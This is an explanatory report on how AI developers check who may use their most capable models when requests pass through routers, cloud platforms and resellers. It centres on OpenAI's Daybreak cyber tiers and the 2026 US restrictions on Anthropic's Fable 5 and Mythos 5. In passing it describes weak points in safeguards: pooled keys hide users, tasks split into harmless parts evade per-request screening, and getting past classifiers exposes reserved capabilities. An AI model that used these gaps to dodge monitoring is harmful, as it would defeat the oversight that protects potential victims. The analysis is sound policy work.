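# Eligibility checks for access to powerful AI systems through third-party intermediaries

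## Who stands between an AI developer and its users

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use eligibility checks to limit who may use their most capable systems. A customer or user must meet requirements on identity, location, ownership, purpose or security before getting access. Some checks are meant to stop people who would misuse the systems from getting help with computer intrusion or dangerous biology. Others shut out customers from certain countries, or companies that want to copy the model.

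A developer can check a customer who opens an account on its own website. Many people instead reach the models through a cloud platform, a router, a reseller or an application. These businesses are intermediaries between the developer and the end user, the person or organisation that writes the requests and receives the answers. The developer's customer is then the intermediary, so checking that customer reveals little about the end user.

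### One request, four companies

An engineer at a small firm might ask a coding assistant why a server keeps crashing. The assistant's maker adds its own instructions and some of the firm's code to the question, then sends everything through an API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. The request includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. It goes to a router (also called a gateway), a service that offers many developers' models through one interface and forwards each request to one of them.

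The router may have an account with the developer, or it may pass the request to a cloud platform that runs the developer's model. OpenRouter, a large router, connects to more than 80 providers, among them Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, according to Marks, in *OpenRouter*, a company profile from the research arm of the investor Contrary. With all four links present, the usual arrangement looks like this, though terms differ from contract to contract:

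| Company | Has a contract with | Who pays it | What text it sees | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | The engineer's firm and the router | The engineer's firm | Question and answer in full | Closes the user's account |
| Router | The application maker and the cloud platform | The application maker | Normally everything it forwards | Cuts off the application maker, or one user if it can tell users apart |
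| Cloud platform | The router and the developer | The router | What its servers process | Cuts off the router |
| Developer | The cloud platform | The cloud platform | Whatever its contract with the platform allows | Trains the model to decline, or withdraws it from the platform |

Contracts join neighbours only. The developer has no agreement with the engineer and may never learn that the coding assistant exists.

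The developer still has one form of control over every request, because training shapes how the model responds wherever it runs. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenAI distinguishes safeguards inside the model from the systems and people around it. Safeguards inside the model stay with it wherever it runs, but eligibility checks are part of the surrounding systems, so their outcome depends on who operates those systems.

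### Why developers sell this way

Intermediaries bring customers to AI developers. Matan Grinberg, the head of the routing company Factory AI, told Axios that routing platforms "put their models in front of more users and more workloads" (*Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but routing has become a large business. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenRouter had 8 million users in May 2026. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, for more than $7 billion according to Marks and more than $8 billion according to Axios.

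Huxiu reports that OpenRouter charges the developers' own prices, takes a 5.5% fee when customers top up their balance, and has annualised revenue above $50 million. If all of that revenue came from the fee, customers were paying in at least $900 million a year.

Only part of this money goes to developers who restrict access. Axios found that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, ranked by the number of tokens (units of text) processed, were all open-weight, meaning their parameters are public. OpenAI had one model in the top ten and Anthropic had none. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without an account, so the developer can't check users' eligibility. Restricted models tend to cost more per token, so their share of spending is probably larger than their share of traffic.

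Buyers use intermediaries because one API key replaces a dozen integrations and the router can switch providers when one fails. For developers, an intermediary also handles billing and support for customers too small to deal with individually. Developers have closer ties with cloud platforms. For example, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was for a time its exclusive cloud provider. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the two companies revised their contract at least three times (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*, 2026).

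Routers also make models easy to swap, which Axios notes could reduce developers' profit margins. A developer that tightens its rules for routers may therefore be protecting its prices as well as its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

### Direct model access and its borderline cases

Intermediaries differ in how much access to a model they give their users. Some provide direct model access, which lets others send their own requests to the model, while others offer applications that use the model for their own features. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, make this distinction. A service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models" needs prior approval, but an application does not need it solely because a model powers its features. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, takes a similar approach in its customer contract,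 which allows customers to build the API into their own products and offer the bundle to end users.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers build applications on the API but barred them from reselling or leasing access to their accounts and from buying or selling API keys. Under those terms, a router that forwards strangers' requests without sharing its API key could be considered an application or, on a strict reading, a reseller.

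The coding assistant from the example becomes harder to classify once its maker adds a menu of models, because choosing from a menu resembles using a router. If the assistant works only inside its own editor, wraps every question in its own instructions and uses the answers to change files, the model still powers a feature, and OpenAI's exemption seems to cover it. If the maker also issues keys that let customers' own programs call the models, those customers have direct access. Offering an editor as well would not exempt the maker, because the exemption covers only services that would need approval "solely" for integrating a model. If the user instead enters an API key from her own account with the developer, she is the developer's customer, and the developer can check her.

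The distinction between routers and applications such as coding assistants works quite well for classifying services but less well for classifying risks. Someone who types a question about malware into a coding assistant's chat box may get much the same answer as they would through a router.

When a parent company shares one key among its subsidiaries, it is unclear whether they count as third parties, a term OpenAI does not define in its usage policies. OpenAI's contract terms, as hosted by the reseller Carahsoft, allow for an affiliate to have its own workspace and organisation ID. *OpenAI business terms*, on the contract archive ConductAtlas, quotes a clause from August 2026 that makes the customer "responsible and liable for all acts and omissions of its Affiliates". Both passages suggest treating a subsidiary as part of the customer, so the parent probably does not become a router. But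 with one shared key, the developer cannot see which subsidiary sent a request. The traffic may therefore not reveal that a subsidiary is in an excluded country or has a second owner whom the developer would reject.

Whether a gateway program is a router in OpenAI's sense depends on who uses it. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies install on their own servers, does much of what OpenRouter does, and Marks lists Netflix and Adobe among its users. A company that runs LiteLLM for its own staff gives no outsider access, but the program would be a router if strangers paid to use it.

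### What a check can test, and what it unlocks

Identity is the attribute most people think of. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for application makers, advises them to have users register and log in, perhaps with an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. The guide lists these steps under "know your customer" (KYC), a duty taken from banking to establish who a customer is and watch for signs of abuse. The steps differ a good deal in strength. A log-in shows that the same account has come back, and a credit card shows that somebody can pay. Only the ID card gives a name, provided it is genuine and belongs to the person who presents it.

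Location can mean the country where the user is or the country where a company is based. A network address gives some indication of the user's country, but when requests come through a router, the developer sees the router's address instead. Ownership concerns the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls a customer, whatever name is on the contract. Evidence of ownership comes from company records, never from the requests.

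Purpose is harder to check because a security engineer and an intruder may ask the same question about the same software flaw. A developer therefore has to rely on the applicant's own explanation, supported by evidence such as her employer or professional record. The last check, account security, covers what happens after approval. The other checks describe the applicant only when she applies, so if she later shares her password or a thief takes her key, someone else can use the access she was given.

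Passing a check can unlock a capability tier, a level of access with its own model or safeguards. Some tiers offer a separate model that other customers cannot use. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 first to a few partners, with the US government approving access customer by customer, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Other tiers offer the same model with fewer refusals. *Safety checks*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, mentions a special access programme of this kind for the life sciences.

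Access to a separate model is easy to control through an intermediary, because a router either lists the model or doesn't. Fewer refusals are a permission, which the developer must attach to a particular account or user. If the developer attaches it to the router's account, every user behind that account gets it, including those who never applied. To give it to one vetted user, the developer must be able to tell her requests from everyone else's.

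### Why a pooled account hides the user

A pooled account is an account or API key that carries requests from many end users whom the developer cannot tell apart. The key identifies whoever pays, and an ordinary request does not have to identify anyone else. Huxiu explains that OpenAI sees all the users behind one key as a single caller, so if one of them abuses the service, it can only block the whole key.

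OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how automated classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 by risk. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by e-mail. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. An application with thousands of honest users can therefore lose service because of a few others. Suspicious users can also be harder to detect through an intermediary, since a pattern of twenty questions from one person in an afternoon is easy to miss when they are scattered among a million requests from a router.

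OpenAI's remedy is the safety identifier, a code that an intermediary sends with each request so that OpenAI can tell end users apart without learning their names. The intermediary might create the code by hashing a user's e-mail address, which turns it into a fixed string from which the address is hard to recover. OpenAI can then delay responses to requests with a particular code while it runs further checks, or block the code permanently, and it says it cannot currently unblock one.

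The code can pass through several intermediaries. The web-hosting company Vercel runs its own gateway, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes forwarding the code to whichever provider serves the request, including Bedrock, Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Those providers are cloud platforms, so sending the code to them does not necessarily mean that the developer receives it.

OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them, however, and OpenRouter makes its own field for them optional. A code is also only as reliable as the intermediary's registration process. For visitors who have not logged in, both OpenAI and Vercel suggest using a session ID, but a blocked visitor can often get a new one by starting a new session. OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which leaves that task to the intermediary. Even a code that reliably distinguishes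 users does not show who they are, where they live or who owns their employer.

### How a rule travels down the chain

A developer that wants its rule to hold for end users has broadly three options. The first is to check every end user itself. The engineer would prove her identity to the developer and receive a credential, which the application, the router and the cloud platform would each have to pass on unaltered until it reached the model. Today's safety identifiers already follow this route, but the intermediary creates them, so they don't prove that anyone has checked the user. Intermediaries also have a commercial reason to resist, since they would be introducing their customers to a supplier that could sell to those customers directly.

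Requiring the intermediary by contract to do the checking is cheaper. Under the earlier OpenAI terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what its application's users do, and promises not to "permit End Users" to break the rules. This works only if the intermediary collects the necessary facts about its users, each company in the chain writes the duty into its contract with the next, and the developer can find out whether the companies complied.

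A small intermediary may have little to lose beyond its access. The same terms cap a customer's liability at what it paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and its duty to cover third-party claims. That duty is unlikely to arise when a user lies about her country, because the lie harms no third party who would sue.

The developer can also examine and approve the intermediary, then trust it to handle users. OpenAI took this approach with routers in November 2026. Approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement with OpenAI's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). The developer needs a standard for judging applicants and staff to apply it. It also needs evidence after approval, because a router can later change its practices,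 owners or customers. The developer still does not know the end users, but it can inspect the intermediary.

### Checking before access and monitoring afterwards

All of these arrangements can check people before they get access or monitor what they do with it afterwards. OpenAI has switched between the two. In its early years, customers needed approval for any application that served more than five people, according to *Going live*, a chapter of a programming manual published by Packt. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making application makers wait for that approval, and in November it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog of its usage policies. Four years later it brought back prior approval for the services that give direct access.

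A check before access is granted can keep a person out before any harm occurs, but it depends on facts that an applicant can falsify and that may change later. Monitoring is based on behaviour, so it can catch a vetted user who later misuses the system, but only after the first suspicious request has arrived. It also requires text to examine and a way to link separate requests.

Privacy terms can take away both. Some of OpenAI's API customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, except images it flags as possible child abuse material. Its existing safeguards check these requests one at a time, which works for a single flagrant question but not when a person splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the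 text stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), OpenAI's staff receive only a signal indicating the type of suspected activity. The customer can then investigate with its own records, but if the customer is a router, those records may hold little more than another company's API key.

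## OpenAI's vetted access for cybersecurity work

OpenAI was checking identities on its API before it had a special programme for security work. In April 2025 it announced that organisations wanting its most advanced models would have to verify themselves with a government-issued ID. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows down anyone who loses an account and tries to open another. The check links a name to the account, but it doesn't establish what the organisation wants the model for or, if the organisation runs a service for others, who writes the requests. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* links this early check to the stricter rules OpenAI set for cybersecurity users in 2026.

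### From a pilot to Daybreak

Purpose is especially hard to check in cybersecurity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could help someone fix the code or attack it. The company launched Trusted Access in February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the model's extra safeguards, including classifiers that send suspicious traffic to the older and less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI warned that these safeguards could also affect people doing legitimate security work. Individuals could verify their identity online through Trusted Access to face fewer such obstacles, and research teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an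 invitation-only group.

OpenAI then expanded the programme with models that refuse less. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, fine-tuned to accept more security requests and to analyse compiled software without the source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the levels of access differed. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack too, and tested it on the local server.

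In June OpenAI launched Daybreak, a suite of security products that includes Trusted Access, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 10 August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### What Blue and Red unlock

Blue removes the classifiers that normally screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that OpenAI at first released only to customers whom the US government approved. It leaves in place the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. Red adds separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks like finding unknown flaws and combining several of them into one attack.

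*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that OpenAI used to measure the difference. OpenAI gave each model advanced requests, such as bypassing a log-in or gaining higher privileges on a system, and counted how many it carried out. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Lifting the filters makes almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still declines. OpenAI recommends Blue for code review and incident response, but the test is a poor guide to how much Blue helps with those tasks, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for them.

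What a tier unlocks also depends on the model. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these combinations:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
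| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

As newer models replace older ones, the same approval therefore becomes less useful to someone with Blue. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for people with Blue. The company has been cautious with Astra before, delaying its release in August after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

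### Getting access and losing it

Individuals can apply only for Blue. Applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and be in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before starting the identity check, they must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter log-in mode, and register a hardware security key. Persona, an identity-verification company, then runs the check, which includes a government ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

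An organisation's administrator submits its application. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. The person who submits the application form (*Be om Trusted Access for Cyber* in its Norwegian version) should expect a government ID check. They must also provide basic business information, attest that their answers are accurate and promise to report any changes. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

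OpenAI therefore relies mostly on the applicant's own account of their purpose, backed by a legal promise. A false answer is a material breach of contract, but OpenAI still has to discover it. OpenAI says in the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

An individual can lose her approval by turning off Advanced Account Security, no longer having a qualifying hardware key, or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. Even after fixing the problem, she has to go through the eligibility page again, repeat the identity check if the lapse concerned account security, and wait for another review. Support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or to demand more documents before letting it continue.

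After correcting a technical issue in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply under the current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. It apologised but did not say what had gone wrong or how many accounts were affected. OpenAI was able to identify and cancel the approvals that relied on the faulty check, which it could hardly do for users whose identities are hidden behind a router's API key.

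### Where the permission applies

Daybreak is off by default, so approval alone does not change a model's answers. An administrator also has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects.

For staff who sign in to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the workspace owner assigns the permission to a role, and through it to individual user profiles. In Codex, the user then turns on Daybreak with a toggle. On the API, the permission belongs to a project, a subdivision of the organisation's account with its own API keys. Only an owner of the whole API organisation can enable it, and the default project isn't eligible. The customer's software must send a key from the enabled project and set `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. Without this setting, GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, applies its standard safeguards. Sending the setting from an unapproved project doesn't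 give any extra access.

In June, before it introduced these controls, OpenAI told customers to reserve an entire organisation or workspace for internal security work. A company that also sells an application can now keep Daybreak in one internal project and run its customers' requests through others, which partly solves the problem of the pooled account.

The key shows OpenAI that a request comes from an approved project, but any employee or program with the key can send one. A careless or dishonest company could connect its public product to the internal project, and OpenAI would have to detect this from the traffic. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires requests to come from a network address on an approved list. This should stop a thief who copies the key and uses it elsewhere, but not a company that forwards outsiders' questions from its own servers.

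### The hardware passkey rule

From 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October to comply, according to OpenAI's help page. In May, the company had announced a narrower rule requiring individuals using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security by 1 June.

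The rule is meant to stop people from using someone else's approved account. Without it, an intruder who tricked a security researcher into revealing her password could use her permissions without facing an ID check. Biometric Update distinguishes between identity proofing, which connects a real person to an account, and the passkey, which protects that account at every later log-in. The secret part of the passkey stays on the physical key, so a fake log-in page can't capture it.

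OpenAI does not accept passkeys saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, and it must be able to verify signed information about a key's model when the user registers the key. A user who has lost her sign-in methods needs a recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot reset her password or remove the protection, so an impostor gains little by calling the help desk. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

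A passkey doesn't stop a vetted user from willingly helping an outsider, since she can log in herself and type the outsider's question. Organisations follow a separate process. In May OpenAI allowed them to attest that their own log-in systems resist phishing, so OpenAI relies on their word unless it asks for proof. Programs that call the API use API keys, which work without a security key even when stolen, so protection then depends on how well the organisation guards its API keys.

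### The ban on passing access to others

Daybreak does not allow "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for a participant's customers or other outsiders. Proxying means forwarding other people's requests, and embedding means building the model into a product. Under the terms in OpenAI's application form, a participant may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need for it. Without OpenAI's written consent, it may not share or sell the approved credentials, which include the organisation ID, API keys and specific user IDs, or the capabilities behind them. The participant is responsible for everything done with the credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately.

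These terms also give a small company more to lose than OpenAI's ordinary terms do. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers harm, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities and legal fees, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully accept this clause are exempt. The threat is weaker when misuse is hard to trace, because the victim or OpenAI would first have to connect the harm to a particular account.

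OpenAI forbids most customers from passing their access on to others, which avoids the problem of checking users through intermediaries. It makes an exception for security companies in its partner programme. According to TechRadar, businesses such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reports that approved providers can also use them in managed services. A partner's customer may receive only a finding or a patch, rather than direct access to the model. OpenAI's help pages refer companies planning such products or services to the programme but do not specify what checks a partner must run on its own customers.

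### Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock

Vetted customers can still use an intermediary. On 11 August, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) that both tiers were available on Bedrock, the model platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The AWS marketplace listing, *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, names OpenAI as the seller, so AWS is not acting as a reseller in the usual sense here.

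OpenAI vets customers who want access through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS, a customer must enrol in Trusted Access with OpenAI and, once approved, ask its AWS account team for the model. The "OpenAI Services Agreement - Amazon Bedrock" replaces OpenAI's standard services agreement for these customers. The participant terms apply under either agreement, so the ban on sharing credentials and OpenAI's right to suspend access also cover Bedrock.

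According to AWS (2026), the company monitors use of the model with classifiers that flag possible abuse, keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days and processes it automatically. Customers do not have to share their data with OpenAI, and they may ask AWS for zero data retention. Their own administrators decide which employees can use the model and log access with AWS's tools.

Either company should be able to cut off a customer. OpenAI can withdraw its approval under the participant terms, and AWS controls the servers and the customer's account. But OpenAI probably needs AWS's help to enforce a suspension on Bedrock, and without access to the traffic, it has little evidence to justify one unless AWS tells it about suspicious use.

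On OpenAI's own API, Blue is a setting that changes how GPT-5.6 Sol treats a request, but Bedrock gives it its own model identifier, `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol`. AWS can therefore grant or deny access to Blue as if it were a separate model, which is easier for an intermediary to administer than a permission that applies to a user across requests.

OpenAI had been wary of such arrangements four months earlier. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that permissive models might come with limits, especially for uses with zero data retention and for access through third-party platforms, where it "may have less direct visibility into the user, the environment, or the purpose". From the vetting on Bedrock, OpenAI learns who the customer is, but not the environment or purpose of a particular request.

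OpenAI lists Bedrock identifiers for only two Daybreak models, both from the GPT-5.6 generation, and describes access to GPT-6 Cyber only through Codex and its own API. Projects with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber there. OpenAI apparently wants some way to detect misuse of its most sensitive cyber model, even by customers it has already vetted.

### Researchers without a company

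OpenAI has given only a rough idea of the programme's size, saying in April that it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Its announcements and help pages contain no figures for applications, refusals or revocations, so outsiders can't tell what share of applicants OpenAI rejects or how often it catches approved users misusing their access.

Security professionals have complained about obstacles from the start. Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models, and Daybreak's tiers are partly a response. In April OpenAI promoted self-service identity checks as a way to "democratize access", but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone who wanted the best security tools still had to fill in another application form.

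In August OpenAI presented both tiers as open to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as an exception. Independent researchers who look for flaws in companies' software with permission may do the same work as a security firm's employees, but they can't apply for the specialised cyber models or for fewer refusals on Astra unless they work through an approved organisation.

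OpenAI says it wants to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. In April it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, with more automation over time. It also argued that models trained to be more permissive need tighter control. In May it said it expected access to broaden as verification and monitoring improved.

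This is a reasonable defence of Blue, because an individual can meet most of the published requirements with an ID, a paid plan and a security key. It is a weaker defence of Red, because OpenAI must judge whether an applicant can strengthen the "cybersecurity ecosystem", and a well-known security company can show this more easily than an unknown researcher with a good record of finding bugs. OpenAI may have practical reasons to prefer organisations, which have administrators to control access and usually more money to cover a claim. For now, an independent researcher with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but no advantage over other users when she asks the newer GPT-6.2 Sol security questions.

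## US government limits on who could use Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI designed Daybreak's checks itself and could ask applicants for whatever evidence it wanted. In June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic a rule that depended on whether a user was a foreign national, which the company had no reliable way to check. Anthropic responded by shutting down two models for everyone. Two weeks later, the government and OpenAI used a simpler arrangement for GPT-5.6, a list of about 20 approved customers.

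### One model in two tiers

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra classifiers that screen its traffic. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

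Mythos 5 comes without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to let cyber defenders and providers of critical software use an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It also planned to give some biology researchers the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones in place.

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, someone who gets past Fable's classifiers may obtain part of what Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Anthropic therefore required all traffic to both to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Customers who use Daybreak through AWS, by contrast, can ask for zero retention. The traffic Anthropic retains can show a pattern of suspicious questions, but not normally the citizenship of the person asking.

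### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for all customers, but its other models stayed available.

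Fortune (2026) mentioned reports that the White House had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but mentions no deadline, so the figure is unconfirmed. The company later said the order took effect immediately, which would have left it no time to build a new check either way.

Access to Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, exempting Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of organisations and their foreign national employees, from the licence requirement for the model. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return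 of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

Fable stayed offline for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide on its own services the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. It promised to bring Fable back on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when Mythos could return to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

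For four days, some customers could use Mythos, the more dangerous version of the model, but none could use Fable, which had stronger safeguards. This is easier to explain by enforcement than by what the models can do, because Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos, while Fable was open to the public.

### Why a rule about nationality became a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is a fairly narrow claim. Anthropic lacked a way to establish, when a request arrived, whether the person behind it was foreign. It did not say that it knew nothing about its customers or that it could never have built such a check. It already excluded customers by region and owner, and it had approved the Glasswing partners individually. It could presumably also have identified its own foreign employees,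 since US employers have to check their staff's right to work.

A passport could not always settle who was eligible, because export rules count as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. A French engineer living in Ohio as a permanent resident could therefore use Fable, but a French colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa could not. An American on holiday in Lisbon could also use it. A check based on network addresses would wrongly admit the colleague and block the American. A passport check would clear the American, but Anthropic would need a second document from the French engineer to confirm her permanent residence.

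Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so it would have had to collect such documents on a very large scale. It would then have needed to check that each account was still being used by the person who had been approved. Mistakes carried criminal penalties, and a guess based on location or billing address would have been a poor defence.

The letter did not forbid foreigners' access outright, but it required an "individually-validated license", which is hardly practical for a consumer product. Given a few weeks, Anthropic might have reopened Fable to people who proved they were Americans or permanent residents. Access would then have depended on a very long list of approved users, and everyone else would still have lost the model.

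### What platforms and their customers would have had to know

Passing the rule on to the cloud platforms would not have solved the problem. A platform can find out where a corporate customer is incorporated, which covers one part of the legal definition. But it usually doesn't know who works for that customer, and it is even less likely to know who uses an application the customer has built.

To check the engineer whose coding assistant sent her question through a router and a cloud platform, the platform would have to ask the router company, which knows only that the coding assistant's maker has an account. The maker may know the engineer's e-mail address and her employer's name. Probably only her employer has seen her immigration papers, and it has no contract with the router company, the platform or Anthropic. For the rule to work, the employer would have to vouch for her, and each company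 in between would have to pass that assurance on with her requests.

Even employers would have had trouble, since much of their use of a model doesn't begin with someone logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that might call the models in the background. They also had to consider contractors, affiliates, and software that automatically switches to the newest model or to a backup when one fails. The firm warned that indirect use could count as well, which might include a foreign employee reading a report that an agent produced overnight. A company would therefore need to know who can start each program and who receives the results.

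Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

The case raises the question of whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

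Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might reply that access could amount to handing over the technology, because users who send a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the export rules don't treat showing compiled software to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though such software can be turned back into source code with enough effort. The government might do better to argue that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers that theory arguable, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

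Intermediaries could be heavily affected if remote access counts as an export. Mayer Brown warns that companies offering AI products through the cloud could then need licences for foreign users and even for foreign employees who maintain their systems. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic without settling whether remote access is an export.

### GPT-5.6 and the advantage of a short list

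OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked it to stagger the release, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 partners got access at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared their participation with the government. But OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported.

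The three restrictions required the developers to know quite different things:

| Restriction | Who could use the model | What the developer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Anyone who was not a foreign national | The citizenship or residence status of every user |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | More than 100 listed organisations, including their foreign employees | Which organisation held the account |
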